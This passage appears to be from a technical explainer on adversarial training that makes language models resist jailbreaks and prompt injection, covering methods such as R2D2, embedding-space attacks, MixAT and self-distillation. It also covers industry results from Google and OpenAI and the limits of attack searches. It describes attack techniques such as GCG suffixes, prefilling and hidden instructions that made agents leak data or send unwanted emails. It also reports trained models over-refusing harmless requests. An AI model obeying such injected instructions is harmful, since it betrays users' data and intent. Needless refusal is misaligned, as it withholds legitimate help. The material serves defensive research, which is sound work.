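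Adversarial training with these losses doesn't quite fit the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues defined for images, in which the search raises the same loss that the update lowers. Here the search makes one harmful answer more likely, while the update lowers the sum of two losses. The prompt that best elicits the harmful answer isn't necessarily the one that makes the refusal least likely. Xhonneux and colleagues considered running a separate attack for each loss but left it for future work because of the extra computation.

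### Protecting ordinary answers

The same weights produce every answer, so an update that makes refusals more likely after an attack can also make them more likely after a harmless question. Developers counter this by including ordinary conversations, called retain data, in the training. Mazeika and colleagues used UltraChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, and added a third loss:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = -\log p_\theta(\text{helpful answer} \mid \text{harmless prompt})$$

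This loss rewards the model for reproducing the answers in the collection. If those answers are worse than the model's own, it may make the model worse. An alternative is to keep a frozen copy of the original model and penalise the new one for departing from it. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} p_{\text{old}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(v)}{p_{\text{new}}(v)}$$

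where $v$ runs over the possible outputs. Suppose the original chatbot answers "Who is the detective?" 98% of the time and refuses 2% of the time. If the updated one answers 60% of the time and refuses 40%, the penalty is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.60) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.40) = 0.42. It would be zero if nothing had changed. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results with the KL penalty, and Hu and colleagues adopted it as well.

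Neither kind of retain loss stops the model from refusing harmless prompts that look too much like the harmful ones. The harmful requests in *HarmBench* are mostly commands, such as "Give instructions", and one model trained on them apparently learned to refuse commands as much as harmful requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused to explain how to build a bomb when told to, but explained it when asked politely.

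Developers can also adjust the strength of the update after training. Many leave each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and train two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it. This gives $W = W_0 + \lambda AB$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the update and is normally 1. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.5. Larger values made the model more robust, but above 1 it began to refuse many harmless requests. Values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness.

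### R2D2: training on real token attacks

The most direct approach is to run a token search such as GCG inside the training loop. But Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU to make one GCG prompt for a model with 7 billion weights. By the time a search has produced a large set of prompts, further training may have made many of them obsolete.

Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks and improves them as the model changes. Each attack, or test case, consists of a prompt and the harmful opening that the prompt is meant to elicit. Training repeats these steps:

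1. **Sample.** The software draws 8 test cases at random from the pool.
2. **Attack.** It runs 5 steps of GCG on each one against the current model and puts the improved prompts back in the pool.
3. **Update.** It calculates the toward and away losses on the 8 prompts, adds the loss on ordinary conversations and changes the weights to reduce the total.
4. **Refresh.** After every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool, or 36 test cases, so that the search has to start again on them.

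Each test case comes up about once every 22 updates. The model changes in between, but usually not so much that the search has to start over. Mazeika and colleagues use resets to keep the pool varied, because without them it could settle on 180 variations of a few suffixes.

The R2D2 run had 500 updates, each using eight attack prompts, for a total of 4,000. At 20 minutes each, making every prompt from scratch would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours. The run took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours, including training.

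R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral 7B, which had not been trained to chat, so the ordinary conversations had to teach it to chat as well as keep it from refusing everything. The finished model was especially robust against GCG, the attack used in its training.

### Moving the embeddings instead of choosing tokens

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) points out that searching for real prompts takes a lot of computation, whether the search changes tokens or rewrites whole sentences. Embedding-space adversarial training avoids this search by changing the token embeddings directly.

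Xhonneux and colleagues add a small change $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request. The attack begins with the unchanged request and repeatedly applies

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\text{harmful answer} \mid x + \delta^{t})\big)$$

Each step moves every number by $\alpha$ in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely. The procedure is close to applying the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on images, ten times. A limit $\epsilon$ on the size of each $\delta_i$ keeps the embeddings near their starting points. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 5–10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model. They used the perturbed request as $x'$ in the toward and away losses.

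Shifting the embedding of "murderer" by 5% generally produces a vector that isn't the embedding of any token in the vocabulary, so nobody could type the attack into a chatbot. A model that resists every such shift has learned to resist inputs that it will never receive from a user. Whether this also protects it from prompts that users can write has to be tested.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that training against embedding attacks made five small open models more robust to real attacks overall, although PAIR still often succeeded against two of them. When they trained Google's Gemma model the same way but left out the attacks, its robustness did not improve, so the benefit came from the attacks and not just from additional training to refuse. In a few versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks also had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG. That is encouraging, but it concerns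 one small model and one kind of token attack.

Training with one attack step per update made the model about as robust as training with ten, but slightly less useful. Larger values of $\epsilon$ made the model more robust and less useful.

They also tested a version that needs no retain data. It compares the updated model under attack with the original model on the plain request, and calculates how far the balance has shifted towards refusal:

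$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\text{refusal} \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\text{harmful answer} \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\text{harmful answer} \mid x)}$$

The loss is $(h - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, so training moves $h$ toward a particular value instead of making it as large as possible. With $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the target is $h = 2$, where the odds that the model refuses rather than gives the harmful answer are $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what they were in the original model. A larger $h$ increases the loss again, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

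### Starting from a paraphrase

An embedding attack explores the close surroundings of one request. A paraphrase with entirely different words lies far outside them. The method in *MixAT*, mixed adversarial training, addresses this by moving the starting point. It first rewrites the harmful request as real text and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version. In symbols, the set of permitted attacks on a request $x$ is

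$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

where $R(x)$ contains the paraphrases and $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the size of the perturbation.

Dékány and colleagues used a language model and 40 persuasion strategies to paraphrase the harmful requests, at a cost of less than a dollar per training run. Each training batch had a 50% chance of starting from paraphrases and otherwise started from the plain requests. Both kinds of batch then received embedding perturbations. The model remained weak against persuasive rewording if there were too few paraphrases, but too many could make it worse at refusing plain harmful requests, because it trained on too few of them.

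Dékány and colleagues tried a simpler mixture that alternates between paraphrases and perturbed plain requests without combining them, and generally found it less effective. They also replaced a tenth of the training attacks with perturbed GCG prompts. This helped against GCG, the main remaining weakness of their method, but made training take about five times as long.

Another of their experiments tests whether training needs new attacks as the model changes. They generated all the attacks against the original model and trained on that fixed set. They then counted the requests for which at least one of their test attacks got a harmful answer. For Zephyr-7B, this share was 12.5% with fresh attacks and 25% with the fixed set, and for Llama 3 8B it was 25% and 52.5%. Once the model has learned to handle an old attack, further training on it does little to expose the model's remaining weaknesses.

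### What the search costs

The main reason to use embeddings is that they require less computation. A forward pass runs an input through the model, and a backward pass calculates a gradient. For one R2D2 example, each of the five GCG steps takes one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient, plus 512 forward passes to test candidate suffixes, for a total of 2,570 passes. Ten steps in embedding space take one forward and one backward pass each, for a total of 20, so an R2D2 example takes about 128 times as many.

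Sheshadri and colleagues compared the number of passes in entire training runs on Llama 2. Their baseline was plain refusal training, which applies the toward and away losses to harmful requests without any attack. R2D2 took about 6,558 times as many passes as the baseline, and embedding-space training took 9 times as many. Dékány and colleagues estimated the monetary cost of training Zephyr-7B.

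| Method | What it trains against | Passes, compared with plain refusal training | Estimated cost for Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | GCG prompts | 6,558 times | $192 |
| Embedding-space training | Perturbed requests | 9 times | $20 |
| MixAT | Perturbed requests and paraphrases | not measured | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG | The same, plus perturbed GCG prompts | not measured | $80 |

R2D2 needs more than 700 times as many passes through the model as embedding-space training, but it costs only about ten times as much money. Much of the difference is probably because a GPU can test many GCG candidates at once, while Sheshadri and colleagues counted every pass separately. They also found that R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU-hours as a method that perturbs both embeddings and hidden activations. MixAT was cheaper than embedding-space training alone because it used 300 updates instead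 of 760.

Any developer can afford $192 to train a 7-billion-parameter model this way. But Dékány and colleagues found that the cost rises roughly in proportion to model size, and a developer may want to repeat the training many times with different settings.

### Does the training reach past the first words?

A refusal is usually short and begins in one of a few ways, so training can easily produce one by making "Sorry" the most likely first word while leaving the probabilities of most later words in the harmful answer unchanged. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary safety training often does roughly this. The training mainly affects the first few tokens of the reply, so once an attack gets past them, little prevents the model from giving the harmful answer.

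Anyone who runs an open model can get past its refusals by writing the first words of the reply, which is called prefilling. If the detective-novel chatbot's reply already starts with "The murderer is", it no longer matters how likely the chatbot was to start with "Sorry". An attack prompt can have the same effect by making the model likely to open with those words itself.

Adversarial training reduces harm from prefilling. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, prefilling attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 28% of the time before training, 7% after R2D2 and 4% after embedding-space training. These rates measure only harmful answers, and a model that stops producing harmful text after a compliant opening hasn't necessarily learned to refuse.

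Akhondzadeh and colleagues examined what such models write instead. They took 59 harmful answers by Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and had various models continue each answer from its first 1 to 16 tokens. One was a version of Qwen trained with distributional adversarial training (DAT), the method of Hu and colleagues, which applies embedding perturbations to prompts found by diffusion inpainting. Without any of these tokens, this model almost always refused. With eight tokens, it never refused directly. It complied in a small share of cases, but its output usually became incoherent. When asked for a program that secretly records keystrokes, it once wrote two ordinary lines of code and then repeated the Chinese word for "why".

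The DAT model's usual refusals also suggest that it had learned a particular sentence. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sent it each of 100 plain harmful requests 1,000 times, and 99.66% of the replies were identical. For the original Qwen model, the most common reply made up only 0.03%. They also measured how likely each model was to produce refusals from a fixed list, and found that DAT had made the DAT model's standard refusal more likely and other refusals much less likely.

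Their first proposition explains how this can happen without affecting the training loss. If training never tests the model after a particular compliant opening or any continuation of it, two models can have the same loss even though one always goes on to refuse after that opening and the other never does. The two models' overall refusal rates differ by at most the probability of producing the opening. If the chatbot starts one reply in a thousand with "The murderer is", their refusal rates in an ordinary test would differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.

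The away loss doesn't fully close this gap because it only lowers the probability of one recorded harmful answer. If that answer begins "The murderer is", the model can reduce the loss by starting with "It was" and still name the same person.

The proposition assumes that a model's behaviour after one opening can change independently of its behaviour after another. In a real network, the same weights affect both, so training on one opening often influences others. The proposition therefore proves that the loss permits shallow refusals, not that training must produce them. Depth also appears to vary with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard training on pairs of better and worse answers with a version that presents the examples in a planned order, or curriculum, and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between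 the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the curriculum. The curriculum models were also more robust to prefilling.

### Learning to recover from a bad start

Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, drawing the harmful openings from a fixed set. In adversarial self-distillation (ASD), Akhondzadeh and colleagues instead had the attacked model generate its own openings.

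ASD uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student receives the attack prompt, and the teacher, whose weights stay frozen for the round, receives the original harmful request. The teacher usually refuses that request without being told to, but the researchers can also instruct it to refuse. The student generates a reply. At every token, the software calculates both models' probabilities for the next token, given the student's reply so far. It then adjusts the student's weights to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

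Suppose an attack gets the student chatbot to write "The murderer is". The student may then give an 80% probability to the murderer's name and 20% to "something I can't reveal". The teacher sees the same three words after the plain question, and may give 5% to the name and 95% to the alternative. ASD measures the gap with a KL divergence weighted by the student's probabilities:

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.05} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.95} = 1.9$$

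Reducing this number makes the student more likely to turn back in mid-sentence. Training on a standard refusal would never have visited that sentence.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the two copies' chances of eventually refusing can differ. If the KL divergence between their complete continuations after an opening is $K$, the limit is $\sqrt{K/2}$, so a $K$ of 0.02 would keep the chances within 10 percentage points of each other. The result is useful only if the teacher tends to recover, and the loss used in practice approximates $K$.

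This part of the training uses only replies that a judge classifies as harmful. To protect ordinary behaviour, the training also penalises the student for departing from the teacher on harmless prompts. After each round, the student becomes the next teacher, and the researchers attack it again with GCG, PAIR, best-of-N, diffusion inpainting and AutoDAN, a search that evolves readable prompts. For Qwen, about 228,000 attempts in the first round left 5,784 successful prompts to train on, covering 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. The fifth round left 11, covering nine behaviours.

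ASD-Qwen still refused in a substantial share of cases when its answer was prefilled with eight compliant tokens, and it refused more often than DAT-Qwen at every prefill length. ASD had no such advantage on Llama 3 8B. With eight prefilled tokens, the ASD and DAT models both gave harmful answers 9% of the time, and the DAT model refused outright more often (16% against 6%).

ASD had the better attack results on both models. The table shows the share of 100 new harmful requests for which at least one attack worked, and the share of 250 safe prompts that each model answered. The safe prompts come from XSTest, a collection designed to detect over-refusal.

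| Model | Broken by at least one attack | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-14B with DAT | 44% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-14B with ASD | 14% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 100% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B with DAT | 47% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B with ASD | 8% | 44% |

PAIR accounts for much of the difference. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' version of PAIR succeeded on 35% of requests against DAT-Qwen, whereas Hu and colleagues measured 0% with theirs and 18% in total across all attacks. ASD's training also used the same kinds of attack as the test, though with different requests, while DAT's training did not include PAIR. On Llama, ASD did slightly worse than DAT against best-of-N and against plain requests repeated many times.

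The models refuse many safe prompts, which is a serious problem. ASD-Qwen refused 68% of harmless prompts that use a word with a second, violent meaning, such as "kill", compared with 8% for the original model. It called ending a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for it. The problem hardly shows up in multiple-choice tests of knowledge, where ASD changed scores by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

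After one round of training without harmless prompts, Llama answered none of the safe prompts, compared with 76% when harmless prompts were included. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tried training Llama on the teacher's full written answers instead of its token probabilities. After three rounds, attacks worked on only 2% of requests, but the model answered just 3.6% of safe prompts. With ASD it answered 44%, but half of the harmless prompts in that run were chosen because they resembled harmful ones, so the data may account for part of the gain.

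## How much does it help, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training usually makes the attacks used in training much less successful, but it rarely stops them completely. The gain against other kinds of attack ranges from large to almost nothing. The most common drawback is over-refusal, which some developers have largely avoided through their choice of training data.

### Stories without injuries

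Ziegler and colleagues wanted a task simple enough that they could aim for near-perfect reliability. In their system, a language model trained on fan fiction reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. That sentence may contain anything except a new injury to a person or animal. Injuries include anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, as well as illness and death.

A second model, a classifier with 304 million weights, estimates the probability that the proposed sentence contains an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the software discards the sentence and generates another with the story model, up to 100 times. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to eliminate failures in which the classifier lets an injury through.

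They trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples and then attacked it in three rounds:

1. **By hand.** Contractors wrote story excerpts with an injury in the last sentence that the classifier scored below 5%. This added 1,492 training examples.
2. **By paraphrase.** GPT-3 rewrote these examples with new names and details, and the researchers kept 12,514 versions that the classifier accepted.
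3. **With a tool.** Contractors edited excerpts in a program that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word brought up a list of replacements, ordered by how far each would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

People labelled all the results, and many contained no injury, including 79% of the paraphrases. The researchers trained a new classifier after each round. They removed ordinary examples to keep the total number constant, so an improvement could not come from more data.

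The attacks became harder. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 31 to 67). Most examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so the remaining failures were mostly old ones that the attacks had missed rather than new ones that the training had created.

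Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, and one of the versions in between missed three.

Much of this reliability came from a very strict threshold, which the researchers lowered from 5% to about 0.2% for the final tests. They estimated that the filtered system would then produce about 3 injuries per 100,000 sentences with the original classifier and 2.2 with the final one, but the margins of error overlapped almost completely. Even halving the rate, from 3 to 1.5, would have been hard to detect. People would have had to label about 800,000 sentences from each system to expect 24 failures from one and 12 from the other, a difference that would rarely occur by chance.

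The injuries that got past the final classifier also seemed milder. In the worst of ten examples that fooled the original, a character who claims to be fine has lost a hand. In the worst of ten for the final classifier, a dead woman meets her father in the afterlife, which implies that he has died too. But only one researcher rated these examples, and the contractors had little reason to look for blatant injuries, because they were instructed to get the score as low as possible.

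When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found much worse failures. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Daniel Ziegler (dmz, 2022) describes one that a colleague found in about 40 minutes with the tool. The text describes a peaceful scene in a garden, followed by a sentence that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier assigned a 0.10% probability to an injury.

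Ziegler now considers the project's first announcement too positive. He suspects that the classifier mostly learned to recognise features typical of the contractors' examples. Many contractors reused a few simple tricks, and the team updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to find new tricks. The classifier may also have been too small to learn the task. With the threshold at 50%, it accepted more than 99% of a separate set of tool-made examples, most of which contained injuries.

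### R2D2, attack by attack

R2D2, a model trained against GCG suffixes, shows how uneven the benefit can be. Mazeika and colleagues used 400 harmful requests to compare it with two models of about the same size. Zephyr 7B comes from the same base model as R2D2, but its developers didn't train it to avoid harmful answers. Meta trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse, using several rounds of attacks written by people.

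| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| GCG suffixes transferred from other models | 61.1% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Jailbreaks collected from the internet | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Persuasive paraphrases | 32.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% |
| Few-shot generation | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
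| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP, a version of PAIR that explores several branches | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

Compared with Zephyr, R2D2 cut GCG's success rate by more than 90%, but PAIR's by less than 20% and TAP's by less than 10%. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the gains were smallest against the attacks least like GCG, and suggest training against several kinds of attack.

Llama 2 has the opposite pattern. GCG works best against it, while attacks in readable language seldom work. This is consistent with its training on human-written attacks, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish the cause. Averaged over the study's 16 methods for text-only models, including simply sending the request, attacks succeeded about 62% of the time on Zephyr, 19% on R2D2 and 8% on Llama 2.

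R2D2 also complied with some harmful requests that used no attack. On 200 self-contained requests, Zephyr complied 83% of the time and R2D2 1%. Another 100 requests came with a supporting text, such as a voter's profile accompanying an instruction to write her a personalised email with a false claim about an election. On these, Zephyr complied 86% of the time and R2D2 48%.

### What Google and OpenAI have reported

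Google and OpenAI have published results for their own models since 2025. Most concern prompt injection, because the models now read emails and web pages and act on them for users.

Google DeepMind used adversarial training in developing Gemini 2.5. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the researchers first generated conversations in which the model uses a tool such as email and has access to private data. They then used automated searches to produce thousands of hidden instructions that got the model to leak the data. To get good answers for training, they added a warning not to reveal private information and kept the replies that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. This taught the model to carry out the user's request, such as summarising an email, rather than refuse.

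The researchers then searched for new attacks on Gemini 2.5. The table shows the share of test conversations in which the best hidden instruction extracted a passport number. The training included attacks through email but not through the calendar.

| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
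| Actor-critic, which also writes readable text | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search, which adds random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. Some of the protection carried over to the calendar, but hardly any of it worked against TAP. TAP's best calendar attack took 2,160 queries on Gemini 2.5, half the 4,320 it took on Gemini 2.0. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model. The researchers think its greater capability made it easier to attack with ordinary language, so the training may have helped more than the table indicates.

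A weaker test would have made the results look much better. When the researchers reused 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, the attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%.

An OpenAI experiment gives a cleaner comparison because it tests the same model before and after training. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions take priority when they conflict. System messages rank highest, followed by messages from the application's developer, messages from the user, and text returned by tools. In a typical task, the system message tells the model never to reveal a PIN, and a lower-ranking message is designed to extract it.

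A short program checks each reply for the PIN, so the training doesn't depend on a fallible judge. For every task, an attacker model revises its message after each failed try, as in PAIR, up to a fixed limit. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final version several times and is trained by reinforcement learning on the program's scores. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

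Across 16 tests, the share of replies that respected the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the model and offered bounties for success. They succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, though they made more attempts per task against the trained one (52 on average, compared with 33). The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%.

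The training also made the model handle harmful requests more safely, although it didn't include any. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. But when Guo and colleagues froze the model and trained a new attacker against it, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes similar training for an AI agent that operates a web browser. An automated attacker had found that a hidden instruction in an email could make the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent on such attacks, prioritizing those that still worked, and released the new version to all users. It published no success rates and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to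 ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the strongest version, Sol, had one-sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's test of direct prompt injection. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gave a failure rate of about 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct attacks. When the attacks arrived through tools or outside content, they succeeded 3.77% of the time. The low rate for direct attacks is impressive, but it was measured with the same attacker that supplied the training data.

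OpenAI reports that its later model, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, even over longer interactions. OpenAI credits new training techniques and used its latest automated attackers to check the improvement.

### Over-refusal

Even an overcautious model answers most ordinary questions, so they are a poor test of over-refusal. XSTest therefore uses 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. A model with a low score handles these borderline cases badly, but it doesn't necessarily refuse everyday questions as often.

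Hu and colleagues measured compliance with XSTest alongside robustness and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These are their results for several versions of Llama 3 8B:

| Training | Safe XSTest prompts answered | MMLU | Requests broken by at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 66.0% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Embedding-space training | 46.4% | 63.7% | 88% |
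| MixAT with GCG | 45.6% | 61.2% | 77% |
| Inpainting prompts without perturbations | 53.6% | 64.4% | 88% |
| DAT (inpainting prompts with perturbations) | 46.4% | 63.9% | 36% |

Embedding-space training and DAT each reduced the number of safe prompts answered from 165 to 116, but DAT left far fewer requests open to attack. The same increase in over-refusal can therefore bring different amounts of protection, sometimes very little.

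Hu and colleagues also tested circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the hidden activations behind harmful answers. The model with this defence answered 67.2% of the safe prompts, but its training data had included XSTest, the test used here, which may have raised its score. Scores from different studies also aren't directly comparable. The original Llama 3 8B answered 66% of the safe prompts in this study, but 80% in the experiments on adversarial self-distillation.

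OpenAI's experiment shows that over-refusal is at least partly avoidable. Guo and colleagues included harmless tasks that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Refusing these tasks counts as a failure. The model's score rose from 79% to 100% on new tasks of this type, but barely changed on a similar set from another source, from 91% to 90%. The second result is a better guide to how the model would treat unfamiliar requests.

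### Effects on ability and style

Multiple-choice scores usually change little, as the MMLU column shows, but Qwen2.5-14B trained with DAT fell from 86.2% to 81.6% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Google reported no loss of general ability in Gemini 2.5 and disputed the common view that adversarial training always makes a model worse.

The effect can be more visible in conversation. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability marked out of 10, while the developer's chat version of the same base model scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as preserving general performance, which seems to understate the drop a little.

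GPT-5-Mini's scores in science and mathematics were unchanged or slightly better after its training. But its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%, and its score on a measure of the style users prefer fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

### People and computers

People have to label the attacks that people write, and labelling can take more work than writing them. Ziegler and colleagues used more than 100 labellers, although 25 of them did over 95% of the work. Two people labelled every example in the final tests, with a third settling disagreements. The first two disagreed on 0.4% of the ordinary examples but on 10% of the adversarial ones, because an attacker who tries to lower the classifier's score tends to write examples in which the injury is ambiguous. Training the classifiers also took 1,200 GPU-hours, in 100 runs of 12 hours each.

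Automated searches replace much of this labour with computation. The security company NeuralTrust reports that OpenAI searched GPT-5.6 for jailbreaks that work on many requests, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one A100, a common data-centre GPU. The whole R2D2 run took 128 hours on the same type of GPU, less than one five-thousandth of that time. Attacks can be far cheaper. Google's researchers needed less than $10 to create a highly successful hidden instruction for Gemini 2.0 Flash before it had any defences.

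### Adjusting the trade-off

The simplest control is a threshold like the one in the injury experiment. At 0.2%, the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless examples, yet people liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, because the system could replace each rejected sentence with a new attempt. It discarded 50–60% of the sentences it generated, so it needed 2 to 2.5 attempts for each one it kept. A chatbot that refuses a harmless question usually gives the user nothing, so its users would lose much more from the same strictness.

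For a chatbot, developers can change the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model on harmless prompts. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ combines the toward and away losses. Suppose that a change to the weights would lower $L_{\text{adv}}$ by 0.3 but raise $L_{\text{KL}}$ by 0.1. The total falls only if $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ is less than 3, so a larger value rules this change out and keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Hu and colleagues varied this weight and the number of attack steps, and plotted robustness to inpainting against compliance with XSTest. At every level of compliance they compared, DAT was more robust than embedding-space training or MixAT.

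Comparing models at equal compliance also shows which training prompts work best. From the 1,000 inpainting prompts for each harmful behaviour, Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective and another on the 16 least effective. At equal compliance, the first model resisted inpainting on 78% of requests and the second on 39%. Raising the number of effective prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 also cut the success rate of inpainting from 54% to 22%, while compliance stayed at around 40%.

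The harmless examples matter just as much. Guo and colleagues repeated their training without the tasks that punish refusal:

| Average score (higher is better) | With these tasks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction hierarchy | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Avoiding needless refusals | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Safety | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Helpfulness on sensitive requests | 77.3% | 61.3% |

Leaving these tasks out made the model slightly safer but much less useful. Most developers would probably keep them unless even a rare failure would be very serious.

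The balance can differ between users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This spares other users the extra refusals, but it depends on flagging the right people.

Developers can also add protection outside the model's weights and rely less on training. In OpenAI's experiment, a second copy of the trained GPT-5-Mini checked each reply for violations, which lowered the human attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%. For Gemini 2.5, adding the warning about private information cut TAP's success rate on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training, so in this case most of the protection came from the warning. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want the model to share their private information with someone they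 trust.

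## If the search finds nothing, is the model safe?

After enough rounds of adversarial training, the search may find no more failures. In the experiments on adversarial self-distillation, the fifth round of attacks on Qwen still found 11 successful prompts. If a sixth round had found none, the researchers would have known only that their attacks no longer worked. The model might still have had failures that those attacks couldn't find.

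### A tiny part of a very large space

A standard run of GCG tests 256,000 suffixes out of about $10^{90}$ possible ones (32,000 tokens in each of 20 positions). A computer that had tested $10^{18}$ suffixes every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one in $10^{54}$ of them. Real prompts can also be far longer than 20 tokens.

A search can miss a huge number of failures. If one suffix in a billion worked, there would be about $10^{81}$ working suffixes, but trying 256,000 random suffixes would give only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding one.

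GCG does much better than random draws because it follows a score, but its results depend on how good that score is, and the score measures only how the reply opens. A search that changes one token at a time can also get stuck when a working suffix differs from the current one in several places and every step in between scores worse.

Some searches learn to raise the score without finding a real failure. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to make a model print a target phrase, and scored each attempt by how likely the phrase became. The attacker could choose both the phrase and the text around it. It learned to repeat one string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. These attempts scored highly but revealed almost nothing about the defence.

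A yes-or-no score is harder to game, but it doesn't show which failed attempts came closer to succeeding. Nasr and colleagues therefore had another language model comment on each failed attack on an AI agent and grade it from 1 to 10.

### Tests with a known answer

A failed search would be stronger evidence of safety if the same search reliably found failures that were known to exist. Carlini and colleagues ran this check in 2023, after first using two leading attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, to try to make chatbots produce toxic words. Both attacks search for tokens that lead to a chosen output, and each could use up to 30. On Vicuna, ARCA succeeded 6% or 8% of the time, depending on where in the conversation its tokens were placed, and GBDA succeeded 0% or 1% of the time. These low rates could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

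To find out which, Carlini and colleagues made a set of problems that certainly had solutions. They used GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI, because the method requires an enormous number of queries:

1. **Choose a text with a predictable continuation.** They took passages from Wikipedia. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama".
2. **Try many contexts.** They put different strings of tokens in front of the passage and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. They tried every possible string if there were few enough, and otherwise a million random ones.
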